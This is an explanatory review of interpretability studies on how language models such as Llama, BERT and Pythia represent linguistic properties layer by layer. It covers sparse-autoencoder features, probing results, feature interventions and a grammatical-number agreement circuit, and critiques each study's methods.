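A further test supports some of the features more strongly. The past-tense feature fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 320 sentences with words ending in "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". The contrast feature fired on 76 of 80 sentences with a contrast, such as "I wanted to go out, but it was raining", and on none of those expressing sequence, cause, parallels or conditions. The intransitive-verb feature did about as well at distinguishing intransitive verbs from four other types of verb.

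*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and proposes standards for such claims. Under these standards, a feature's description is well supported if it predicts when the feature fires on new examples, including difficult negative ones, and distinguishes the feature from similar features. The three features just mentioned come close to meeting them. Support is weaker for most of the 145 phenomena because the researchers used the same 50 pairs to choose the features and to score them.

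### The four stages

To see what each layer does, Jing and colleagues ran 50 sentences through Llama and listed the ten most active phenomena at each layer. They then grouped the layers into four stages:

| Layers | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Morphology and basic syntax |
| 3–8 | Complex syntax |
| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics |
| 17–31 | Deep semantics and rhetoric |

An overview figure in the paper puts the boundaries at slightly different layers. The last stage covers 15 layers, almost half the network, so it gives little information about the order of anything within it.

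Fifty sentences are few for a survey of 145 phenomena. A phenomenon that is rare in those sentences is unlikely to reach the top ten at any layer, however well Llama represents it. The researchers also drew the boundaries after seeing the top-ten lists, and they didn't test whether another 50 sentences would give the same boundaries.

Several entries don't fit the stage they are in. The passive is in the first stage, with morphology and basic syntax, although recognising it normally requires at least an auxiliary and a participle. The anaphor, an expression such as "herself" that refers back to something mentioned earlier, is also in the first stage, but coreference came last of the traditional stages in the BERT study by Tenney and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the early features respond to typical words. The word "herself" is enough to show that it refers back to someone,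 but identifying that person requires the rest of the sentence.

Metaphor is among the most active phenomena in two stages. Like many other phenomena on the list, it belongs to both semantics and pragmatics, so the name of a stage depends partly on which domain the researchers emphasise. The pragmatics stage comes before the deep semantics stage, although the traditional order would put the literal meaning of a sentence before its use in context.

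The earlier version of the paper reported a different order for the same model. It presented one representative feature for each of its 18 phenomena, all from layers 7 to 31:

| Domain | Layers of the representative features | Layers of the corresponding stage in *LinguaLens* |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 8–12 | 0–2 |
| Syntax | 17–21 | 0–8 |
| Semantics | 22–26 | 17–31 |
| Pragmatics | 27–31 | 9–16 |

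The representative features follow the textbook order from morphology to pragmatics without overlap. This probably reflects how the researchers chose them, because a phenomenon can have good features at many layers. Ranking phenomena by activity also puts morphology before syntax, but it moves pragmatics from the end of the network to the middle. The conclusion about pragmatics therefore seems to depend on the method.

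Activation strength cannot show which layer a phenomenon belongs to, because it rises with depth in all four domains. Prefixes and politeness would both belong near the top of the network if judged by peak strength. Strengths at different layers are also hard to compare, since each layer has its own dictionary. Ranking the phenomena within each layer avoids that comparison, but makes each phenomenon's rank depend on the strength of the others. In an invented example, the passive rises from a strength of 2 at layer 1 to 4 at layer 20, while ten other phenomena rise from 1 to 6. The passive would drop out of the top ten even though its own features had become stronger.

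The earlier version also tracked eight phenomena across the network by applying the SAE from one layer to the activations of the others. Most of the features were active at most layers. Those inactive in the early layers were mainly semantic, and those inactive in the late layers were mainly syntactic. This supports a loose order with a lot of overlap, much like the alternative that Niu and colleagues proposed for BERT. However, a feature may be inactive at a layer only because that layer represents the same thing in a different direction.

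The metaphor feature from layer 26 shows how much these results depend on the label. It did not activate at layers 2 or 29. At layers 5, 10 and 14 it activated around the words "like" and "as … as", and by layer 19 it covered the whole image used for comparison. But "like" and "as … as" usually mark a simile, so the feature may respond to explicit comparisons, which would be much easier for an early layer to detect than a metaphor without such words.

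### Interventions at layers 8, 18 and 31

Jing and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature changes what Llama writes. They raised the feature's strength to 10 or set it to 0 during generation. GPT-4o then compared the text with the unmodified model's output and judged which showed the phenomenon more prominently. As a control, they repeated this with 25 random features from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the phenomenon became stronger after a boost or weaker after a removal.

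| Phenomenon | Layer | Boost: chosen feature | Boost: random features | Removal: chosen feature | Removal: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 22 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 26 | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

The politeness feature gave the clearest result. In reply to a customer who wanted to place an order, the unedited model wrote "May I have your phone number?" With the politeness feature removed, it wrote "OK, what is your name?" Boosting the linking-verb feature also worked much better than boosting random ones, but removing it made little difference. Boosting and removing the past-tense feature both had small effects. Boosting it made the text incoherent in at least one case, and GPT-4o was instructed to consider accuracy and context as well as frequency,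 which may explain the low success rate.

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests 25 trials for each figure. If so, removing the past-tense feature succeeded 12 times, and removing random features succeeded 11 times. Even the difference between 44% and 20% for politeness would be only 11 successes against 5, so it is fairly uncertain.

To combine the two tests into one score, Jing and colleagues first adjust each success rate $P$ for the control rate $C$:

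$$E_{\text{removal}} = \frac{P_{\text{removal}} - C_{\text{removal}}}{P_{\text{removal}}}, \qquad E_{\text{boost}} = \frac{P_{\text{boost}} - C_{\text{boost}}}{1 - C_{\text{boost}}}$$

They then take the harmonic mean. Politeness scores $24/44 = 0.55$ for removal and $28/68 = 0.41$ for the boost, which combine to 0.47. Linking verbs score 0.23 and the past tense 0.08. If an effect goes the wrong way, they replace it with half its absolute value, so the simile feature gets a positive removal score even though removal did slightly worse than the control. A larger effect in the wrong direction would give a higher score, so the raw percentages are more informative.

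The control for removal is also weaker than it looks. With 128 of 262,144 features active at a time, the average feature is active on one token in 2,048, and GPT-4o saw at most 100 tokens of each text, so removing a random feature will usually change nothing. A stricter control would remove unrelated features that are active as often as the chosen one.

Jing and colleagues suggest that removals have weak effects because other features can take over, a general risk that Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out. But in a second experiment, at layer 26, Jing's team edited up to four features at once for simile and for politeness, with 200 boosts and 200 removals for each. Editing more features made little difference once they allowed for the effects of editing random features. If other features do take over, they must be at other layers or be ones the team had not linked to the phenomenon.

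These tests don't confirm the four stages either. The main experiment edited each phenomenon at a single layer, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with depth. The features' layers also don't match the stages. The past-tense feature is at layer 8, in the stage for complex syntax, while the features for linking verbs and politeness are both in the stage for deep semantics and rhetoric. A feature at layer 31, the last layer, may only make words such as "please" more likely, after earlier layers have detected that politeness is appropriate.

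### Language-specific features in a smaller Llama

A second study from 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, describes a similar progression in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues looked for features that respond mainly to one of 15 languages. They applied SAEs to the output of each layer's MLP instead of the residual stream. This makes a feature's layer somewhat more informative, because that layer's MLP has just written the feature, though it may be repeating information that an earlier layer had already computed.

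A feature counted as specific to a language if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples for that language, and if its firing rate in every other language was less than half as high. Of about two million features, 540 met these criteria. Most of them were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

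Andrylie and colleagues describe features for word endings, function words and punctuation in the early layers, phrases and clauses in the middle layers, and sentence structure, discourse and conversational style in the deepest layers. For example, English features at layers 0 and 2 respond to punctuation and function words, and those at layers 4 and 8 respond to phrases. At layer 15, one feature responds to conversational text and another to formal writing.

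GPT-4.1 wrote a description of each individual feature from the 40 examples that activated it most strongly, with 32 tokens of context. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would fire on 100 other examples, half of which activated it. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This shows that the descriptions contain some information, but not that they identify a feature's linguistic level correctly. Each feature fires in nearly every example of its own language, so most of the examples where it doesn't fire must come from other languages. The description "Thai text" alone would probably have done well. The description of the conversational feature at layer 15 also mentions pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, which would fit the account of the early layers just as well.

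The summary by layer is another source of bias, because Andrylie and colleagues chose to emphasise what is new in the deeper layers, though they acknowledge that many earlier concepts persist there. In Russian, the features at layers 13 to 15 are still largely about word structure. A feature for named entities appears at layer 10, before some features for word forms. Korean features for polite verb endings appear around layer 9, well before the end of the network. The method also selects only features that are very frequent in their language, so it would miss a feature that fires only on the passive or on reflexive pronouns.

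In one experiment, suppressing the English features at all layers reduced accuracy on a set of English pronoun puzzles from 81% to 52%, close to guessing. Accuracy stayed at 81% when only the features in layers 3 to 13 were suppressed. The few English features in these middle layers were therefore not essential for the puzzles, even though the summary associates those layers with the meaning of phrases and clauses.

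In both surveys, many features for word forms appear early and features for larger structures appear later. The surveys differ on pragmatics, which Jing and colleagues place in the second quarter of the network and Andrylie and colleagues place mostly in the deepest layers.

### Coverage of the traditional pipeline

Neither survey was designed to test the pipeline-order claim, and they cover its stages unevenly:

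| Pipeline stage | *LinguaLens* | Language-specific features |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Types of noun and verb, and endings that form nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs; no general tags | Function words and word endings |
| Constituents | Particular structures, such as relative clauses and noun clauses | Phrases and clauses in general |
| Dependencies | Direct objects and a few related categories | Little beyond broad descriptions of sentence structure |
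| Named entities | None | Scattered examples, such as Thailand and Brazil |
| Semantic roles | Only indirectly, through the passive and similar constructions | A passing mention for Vietnamese |
| Coreference | Whether a sentence contains an anaphor | None |

The surveys therefore provide some evidence about the start of the pipeline but almost none about the order of entities, roles and coreference. Jing and colleagues test coreference only in a small experiment on pronouns, separate from their survey.

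The paired-sentence method could fill part of this gap. Researchers could keep "Washington" in both sentences of a pair and change the context so that it names a person in one and a city in the other. A feature that separated the two could not rely on the word itself. For semantic roles, they could compare "Mary pushed John" with its passive, which keeps the roles, and with "John pushed Mary", which swaps them. Scoring these features on new sentences at every layer would bring the method much closer to the tests that Tenney and colleagues ran on BERT.

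## Part of speech in the dictionary of a late layer

Jing and colleagues looked for features matching particular kinds of noun and verb, but not for nouns or verbs in general. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues looked for the general categories in an SAE for layer 30 of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. The features they found distinguish most parts of speech well, but no category depends on a single feature. Much of the information about part of speech is also available from the word alone, before Llama has processed any context.

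### Finding the features for each category

The text came from GUM, a collection of 14,353 English sentences (about 252,000 tokens) with grammatical annotations. It covers genres from academic writing to social media and uses 17 part-of-speech tags. Six tags are for open classes, such as nouns and verbs, which readily gain new words. Eight are for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, and the other three cover punctuation, symbols and anything left over (X).

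The SAE has 131,072 features, 32 for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, and all but 826 of them fired somewhere in the treebank. When Llama split a word into several tokens, Bondielli and colleagues used only the activation for the first. Llama processes text from left to right, so that activation can't reflect the rest of the word. If Llama split "unkindly" into "un" and "kindly", the activation for "un" wouldn't reflect the "-ly" that marks the adverb. This choice probably lowers the scores for long or rare words.

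For each tag $c$, they trained a classifier to separate the words with that tag from all the others. It is a logistic regression on the feature strengths $a_j(t)$ for token $t$:

$$P(c \mid t) = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_j \beta_{c,j}\, a_j(t)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Training penalises the total size of the weights $\beta_{c,j}$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Bondielli and colleagues then ranked the features with positive weights from largest to smallest and asked how many it takes to account for the category. With $L_c^{(k)}$ for the top $k$ features and $T_c$ for the tokens tagged $c$, coverage is the share of those tokens on which at least one of the features fires:

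$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\left|\{\, t \in T_c \;:\; a_j(t) > 0 \text{ for some } j \in L_c^{(k)} \,\}\right|}{|T_c|}$$

The group for a category is the smallest set of top features with at least 95% coverage. For example, if the top noun feature fired on 60% of nouns, the second raised coverage to 80% and the third raised it to 96%, the noun group would have three features. Coverage doesn't measure how often the same features fire on other words, so a small group can still be imprecise.

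The group sizes below follow from the percentages and weight counts in the paper. The last column measures overlap between the groups.

| Category | Features with non-zero weight | Features in the group | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 10,043 | 34 | 0.336 |
| Verbs | 7,404 | 52 | 0.303 |
| Adjectives | 8,877 | 81 | 0.305 |
| Adverbs | 5,218 | 72 | 0.217 |
| Proper nouns | 5,252 | 60 | 0.273 |
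| Interjections | 1,010 | 38 | 0.093 |
| Auxiliaries | 2,651 | 28 | 0.301 |
| Pronouns | 2,623 | 20 | 0.225 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 3,762 | 17 | 0.224 |
| Adpositions (mainly prepositions) | 6,511 | 16 | 0.350 |
| Numerals | 1,001 | 12 | 0.345 |
| Determiners | 2,647 | 11 | 0.350 |
| Particles | 1,694 | 8 | 0.317 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 645 | 4 | 0.261 |
| Punctuation | 2,129 | 7 | 0.333 |
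| Symbols | 460 | 26 | 0.299 |
| X | 916 | 82 | 0.122 |

The open classes need 56 features on average and the closed classes about 15. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of word forms. Coordinating conjunctions need only four features, which could simply be features for words such as "and", "or" and "but". One feature has by far the largest weight in the determiner classifier, but it too may respond mostly to the word "the".

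Word forms can't be the whole explanation, because nouns are an extremely varied class yet need fewer features than adverbs do. If each of the 34 features responded to only one noun, together they could not cover 95% of the nouns in the treebank. At least some of them must respond to a wide range of nouns, even though none represents "noun" by itself.

### How specific the groups are

Together the groups contain 498 different features, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier that used only these features to choose among all 17 tags reached 87% accuracy in cross-validation. Accuracy fell to 69% when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the features with random ones, and to 24% when they replaced all of them. This shows that the selection matters, but the random features are a weak baseline because, like those in the removal tests of Jing and colleagues, they are rarely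 active.

They also checked the groups on sentences that had played no part in selecting them. $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of tokens tagged $c$ on which at least one feature from the group for $c'$ fires. Distinctiveness compares a category's own group with all the groups:

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

The average score is 0.27, compared with a chance level of 0.06 (one in 17) if every group fired equally often. Under the formula, a score of 1 would mean that no other group fires on the words in a group's category. Bondielli and colleagues instead say it would mean that the group fires only on its own category.

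The denominator is the average number of groups that fire on a word of category $c$. For nouns, $M_{c,c}$ is 0.949, so the ratio is $0.949/0.336 = 2.8$. For interjections it is about 10. The closed classes are not consistently more distinctive than the open ones. Pronouns, for example, score lower than nouns. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the groups for closed classes as more selective.

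Another test used short sentences built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "I see the dog" and "I walk". Bondielli and colleagues counted a group as predicting its tag whenever any of its features fired. Average recall was 0.94, so the right group nearly always fired, but precision was only 0.19. Each word has one correct tag, so these figures imply that about five groups fired on a typical word ($0.94/0.19 \approx 4.9$).

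Some of these false alarms come from features that respond to the first token of a text, whatever it is. When the researchers put "1." in front of a sentence, the features that had fired on "I" fired on the number instead. In a sentence as short as "I walk", the first token is half the tokens, so the low precision probably exaggerates how much the groups overlap in ordinary text.

### How much the word itself reveals

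Bondielli and colleagues compared the SAE features with Llama's raw activations at two depths. They also ran a random-tag control like Hewitt and Liang's. Macro F1 gives rare tags as much weight as common ones.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings at layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
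| SAE features at layer 30, random tags | 0.54 | 0.42 |

(One passage in the paper gives the SAE features a macro F1 of 0.97, but 0.78 is the figure in its table and fits the other results.)

They conclude from the gap between 0.88 and 0.54 that word identity plays a minor role. But the layer 0 embeddings, which contain no context, predict the tags as accurately as the SAE features do, which suggests the opposite. A classifier's ability to memorise random tags doesn't measure how much a word reveals about its real part of speech. For example, a classifier might generalise from "kindly" to "slowly" because their embeddings are similar, but this wouldn't help it predict random tags.

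The result is close to the one for BERT, where 89% of tags were correct at layer 0. The near match is partly a coincidence, because the tag sets, texts and probes differ, but in both models context matters for only a minority of words. Context adds 4 points by layer 30 in Llama's raw activations. It added almost 9 points in the edge-probing study of BERT, where the probe could use words on both sides and all the layers at once.

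### The same features at other depths

A result from one layer cannot test the order in which properties become readable across layers, but the layer-30 result shows that part of speech remains readable almost to the end of the network. Part of speech can therefore be called an "early" property only in the sense that it becomes readable early.

In an appendix, Bondielli and colleagues repeated the one-against-rest test at every layer. F1 was roughly stable throughout, with a slight dip in the last few layers. They repeated the search for compact groups at layers 2 and 15:

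| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in all groups combined | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Average distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Features for nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Features for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Features for adpositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Features for subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |

The combined size of the groups barely changes from layer 2 to layer 15, but the groups become much better separated. At layer 2, just 12 features cover 95% of nouns, so these features must be very broad, and the low distinctiveness suggests that groups often fire on words from other categories. Llama may be sharpening the distinctions in the intervening layers, but each layer has its own SAE, so some of the change could come from the dictionaries.

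The paper also reports a small rise in macro F1 for the compact classifier, from 0.77 at layer 2 to 0.81 at layer 30. Its tables give two results for layer 30, 0.76 in cross-validation and 0.81 with a separate test set, so the rise may come from mixing the two evaluations. All of these results are for one task, so testing the pipeline-order claim would require the same measurements for the later stages.

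How well a probe can read part of speech from the late layers also depends on the model's recent training. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained Llama 3 8B further on ordinary text and probed it for nouns, verbs and adjectives at nine depths. Probe accuracy rose by about 1.5 points at the last layer and hardly changed at layer 0.

### Inflection from the first layer to the last

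Inflection is the part of a word's form that marks grammatical properties such as the plural or the past tense. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed every layer of 25 models, including both sizes of BERT, for inflection and for the lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. Their English sentences also came from GUM, but they used the activation at each word's last token, so Llama had processed the whole word.

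This table gives results from their linear probes at five depths, in per cent. Selectivity is again the lead over random labels, in points.

| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-layer BERT: inflection | 93.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
| 24-layer BERT: inflection, selectivity | 29.2 | 45.9 | 52.0 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| 24-layer BERT: lexeme | 89.6 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
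| Llama 3 8B: inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 8B: inflection, selectivity | 4.1 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B: lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

The two models have similar curves for inflection. A probe can mostly read inflection from the word itself, context adds a few points of accuracy in the first quarter of the network, and little changes after that. Inflection also indicates part of speech, because plurals are usually nouns and past-tense forms are verbs. A probe that gets 97% of inflections right must therefore distinguish nouns from verbs most of the time.

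Selectivity changed more, especially in Llama, where it rose from 4.1 to 51.6, mostly because accuracy on the control task dropped. Accuracy on random labels fell from 87.1% to 45.5%, while accuracy on real inflections rose by only 5.9 points. Inflection became slightly easier to read, and words became much harder to memorise, as Hewitt and Liang had also found at the higher layer of ELMo.

The lexeme curves differ more. BERT's late layers lose much of the information that a linear probe can read about which word they represent, while Llama's keep most of it. Li and Subramani caution that lexemes far outnumber inflections, which makes the lexeme task harder and may explain part of the gap between the two properties.

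They found similar patterns for inflection in Chinese, German, French and Russian, with accuracy above 90% at most depths. In Turkish, where words can take many more forms, accuracy was usually between 80% and 90%.

### Do the models use these features?

Li and Subramani also changed activations to turn one inflection into another, such as "-ed" into "-ing". This worked at nearly every depth in most models, but they judged success by whether their own probe's answer changed. The test confirms that the probe reads a simple direction, but not that the model would write a different word.

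Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, came closer to testing whether the model uses such features. They trained an SAE on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B and looked for features related to tense, gender, number and other grammatical properties in 23 languages. For each property and language, they trained a probe and kept the 32 features with the most influence on its output. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. Removing all the features shared by at least two languages cut the probes' average performance to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%.

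Brinkmann and colleagues then had Llama translate sentences while they set a single feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the intended property, such as present tense to past, and usually left the others unchanged. For some properties one feature was not enough, and some interventions produced nonsense. Features with a strong effect on a probe did not always have a similar effect on the text. The experiment is good evidence that Llama can use some inflectional features from the middle of the network, but it covers only that one layer, so it doesn't show whether Llama uses them earlier or later.

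### Function words and content words

An average over all parts of speech can hide differences between them, as de Vries and colleagues found for Dutch. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, looked for such differences without a probe or a dictionary. They followed eight parts of speech through every layer of two BERT-type models and two next-word models (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B).

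Their main measure is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbouring activations vary. To estimate it, they counted an activation's neighbours within a certain distance and then within a smaller one. If the smaller radius is $\tau$ times the larger, and the average counts are $k_A$ (smaller) and $k_B$ (larger), then

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\log(k_A / k_B)}{\log \tau}$$

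If halving the radius leaves a quarter of the neighbours, the dimension is 2, and if it leaves a sixteenth, the dimension is 4.

Vallisa and colleagues report that function words, such as determiners and pronouns, expand into more dimensions earlier than content words and contract sooner. They suggest that a model first leaves a function word's relation to the surrounding words undetermined and then resolves it. The pattern is less clear in Llama, where adpositions peak at layer 4 and pronouns and determiners at layer 9, but all eight categories peak at layer 15, and pronouns and determiners peak again at layer 19.

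A classifier given only such geometric measurements, from all layers of all four models, identified the correct part of speech, out of seven, for 53% of words, compared with 17% when the measurements were shuffled. Vallisa and colleagues conclude that geometry reflects grammatical role independently of the word itself, but word frequency may explain part of the result. A word like "the" occurs many times in one document, and its near-identical copies will be each other's neighbours in the early layers.

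### The current word or the next one?

In a next-word model, "part of speech" can also refer to the word the model is about to predict. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity indicates whether the next word will be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Function words come early as predictions too. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which traces how predictions form across the layers, the leading candidate at layer 10 was almost twice as likely to be the model's final choice when that choice was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

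Vallisa and colleagues argue that the last layer of a next-word model represents the upcoming token instead of the current one. The inflection results suggest that some information about the current word remains. Between the middle and the end of the network, accuracy on the current word's inflection fell by 1.2 points in Llama 3 8B, compared with 2.9 points in the 24-layer BERT. It fell by 5.9 points in the 36-layer GPT-2, so next-word models differ considerably from one another.

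At layer 30, a feature that represents the current word's part of speech could easily be confused with one that predicts the next word's. A feature that helps Llama predict a noun would often fire on determiners and adjectives, because nouns tend to follow them. The classifiers could then use it to recognise determiners, even if it represents the next word. Bondielli and colleagues found that the groups for adjectives and nouns often fire on the same words, which they attribute to adjectives modifying nouns. The groups could also overlap because their features help predict the next word. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare adjectives before a noun, as in "the loyal dog", with adjectives at the end of a sentence, as in "the dog is loyal".

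## Grammatical number, agreement and clause structure

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the plural is marked on "keys", but a next-word model must use it three tokens later, at "cabinet", to predict "are" rather than "is". Researchers can therefore study separately where a model represents number, how that information moves and where it affects the output. Agreement also has more evidence from interventions than any other part of the traditional pipeline. The 2019 mixing weights suggested that BERT's syntactic information is mainly in a few layers. Newer work suggests a different pattern for grammatical number, while the evidence on phrase and clause structure is less settled.

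### Middle layers in 337 studies

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, with a cut-off of July 2025. Among them were 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was easiest to read, most often the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues add that these studies typically describe the encoding there as "stronger, rather than exclusive", and that the line between "middle" and "upper" varies from study to study. The review therefore supports a peak in the middle layers but does not establish a boundary on either side.

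Most of this literature shows only what information can be read from a model's representations, since just 19% of the work intervenes on a model. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% found the syntactic information they were looking for, with no substantial difference between phenomena. Yet models are more accurate on agreement than on hierarchical structure or negation, so a successful probe is weak evidence of how well a model handles a phenomenon. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the review, so the consensus on middle layers partly reflects one family of models.

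### Small units before the clause skeleton

Several newer syntactic probes build on the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It predicts distances instead of labels. In a dependency parse, a chain of links connects any two words, and the number of links is their distance. The probe learns a matrix $B$ so that

$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \|B h_i - B h_j\|_2$$

comes close to that number for every pair of words. Joining up all the words with the smallest total distance then gives a parse, and the probe's score is the share of the true links that it contains.

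*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines this probe with the expected layer from the BERT layer study, again using mixtures of layers 0 to $\ell$. It divides each parse into a clause skeleton (the main verb and its direct dependents) and the smaller units inside each phrase. In "The concert caused a major stir", the skeleton links "caused" to "concert" and "stir", while the smaller units attach "the" to "concert" and "a" and "major" to "stir". The training set had 40,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia.

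In both sizes of BERT and in all four sentence types tested, the skeleton had the highest expected layer. So an order from simple to complex seems to hold within syntax as well as between the stages of the pipeline. But in two sizes of GPT-2, the small units and the skeleton had similar expected layers. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 also builds structure from one word to the next, which this method can't measure. Still, the GPT-2 result gives no reason to expect BERT's order in the next-word models that most dictionaries describe.

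The same paper tries to link timing to mistakes. It gave BERT 1,000 pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". The smaller BERT assigned the correct version a higher probability in 984 pairs and the larger one in 983. The skeleton had formed earlier than usual when the smaller model failed, and later than usual when the larger one did. The paper infers that the clause is best assembled within a certain range of layers, but the evidence is 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, with opposite patterns. One of the printed failures is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", where both nouns are plural, so a nearby noun of the wrong number can't be the cause.

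### How word distance misleads the probe

Structural probes also make systematic mistakes of their own. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, along with polar probes, which also predict the direction and type of each link. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 sentences generated from a small grammar. They used only one layer per model, so they did not compare depths, but the errors they found also affect studies that do.

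The probes link two words more readily when the words are closer together. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the parse. At depth ten, the probes did about as well as a baseline that used distances between the raw activations. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

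When a single prepositional phrase followed the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe produced more wrong parses than correct ones. It tended to attach both nouns to the verb, and it did worse when the two nouns had the same number. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT.

BERT chose the right verb form in over 98% of the agreement pairs above, all of which have a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. A bad parse from the probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost track of the subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that links between neighbouring words dominate the probes' training data. They also leave open the possibility that the models encode syntax imperfectly, or in a form that no linear probe can capture.

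This bias offers another explanation for the order in BERT. Links within a phrase are mostly short, while links from the verb to its dependents tend to be longer. If a probe needs more layers to recover long links of any kind, the verb's links will appear in later layers even if BERT doesn't build clauses from the bottom up. *Derivational Probing* averages over links of every length, so its results fit both explanations.

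### One plural noun through Pythia-70M

Dictionary studies of agreement trace how information about a noun's number reaches the verb. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find the circuits for agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, two models that predict the next word. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The agreement circuits had fewer than 250 nodes, according to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*.

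Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reused sentence sets from that study and followed individual features through the six layers of Pythia-70M. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each attention and MLP component, so a feature's location shows which component produced it.

Each prompt has a singular and a plural version, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". The next word should agree with "dog" or "dogs", although "woman" is closer. To measure what Pythia was about to write, Solinsky and Pakhomov combined its preferences over 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "is" and "are", into one number $B$, which is higher when singular forms are more likely. They then ran the plural prompt with one feature set to its value from the singular prompt:

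$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{plural, edited}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

Suppose $B$ is 2 for the singular prompt and −2 for the plural one. If the edit raises $B$ to 0 on the plural prompt, the strength is $2/4 = 0.5$, so changing this one feature has half the effect of changing the noun. A similar formula measures the reverse edit, and another version replaces $B$ with the strength of a later feature.

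Solinsky and Pakhomov number the layers from 0 to 5, so their layer 0 is the first layer after the embedding.

| Token | Component | Features | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | Embedding | 97, 108, 365, 1173 and others | Respond to plural nouns |
| dogs | MLP, layer 0 | 47, 134, 829 | Respond to plural nouns |
| that | Attention, layer 2 | 4007 and 1119 | Higher after plural and singular subjects respectively |
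| sees | Attention, layer 4 | 429 | Promotes plural verbs |
| sees | Attention, layer 5 | 966, 993 | Promote plural verbs |
| sees | Output matrix | 3016 and 2871 | Favour singular and plural verbs respectively |

The first two steps need no context. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer of Pythia, so the first MLP receives only the word's own embedding. The embedding features also divide plural nouns by topic. Feature 108 responds mainly to people and occupations, and feature 1173 to objects such as lamps and trucks.

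The noun's number then reaches the end of the prompt by two routes. On the direct route, attention in layer 5 copies it from "dogs" to "sees". When Solinsky and Pakhomov set feature 134 on "dogs" to its value for a singular noun, feature 966 on the last token moved, on average across the sentence set, 75% of the way to its own singular-noun value. One attention head accounted for about 56% of this connection.

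The other route runs through the token after the noun, here "that". After a singular noun, feature 1119 is active on this token and suppresses feature 429, which promotes plural verbs. A plural noun suppresses 1119, so 429 is no longer suppressed. At the output, feature 3016 favours singular verbs by default, and the most important effect of a plural subject is to suppress it.

No feature in the circuit marks the relative clause itself, but the method was unlikely to find one. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept only features whose strength differed between the singular and plural versions of a prompt, and the clause is the same in both. They did find that a plural subject's number spreads through the clause, with feature 429 appearing on all the clause's tokens. This can cause mistakes in prompts like "The boys that the mother", where the next verb should agree with "mother". Removing feature 429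 from the last token made singular verbs more likely.

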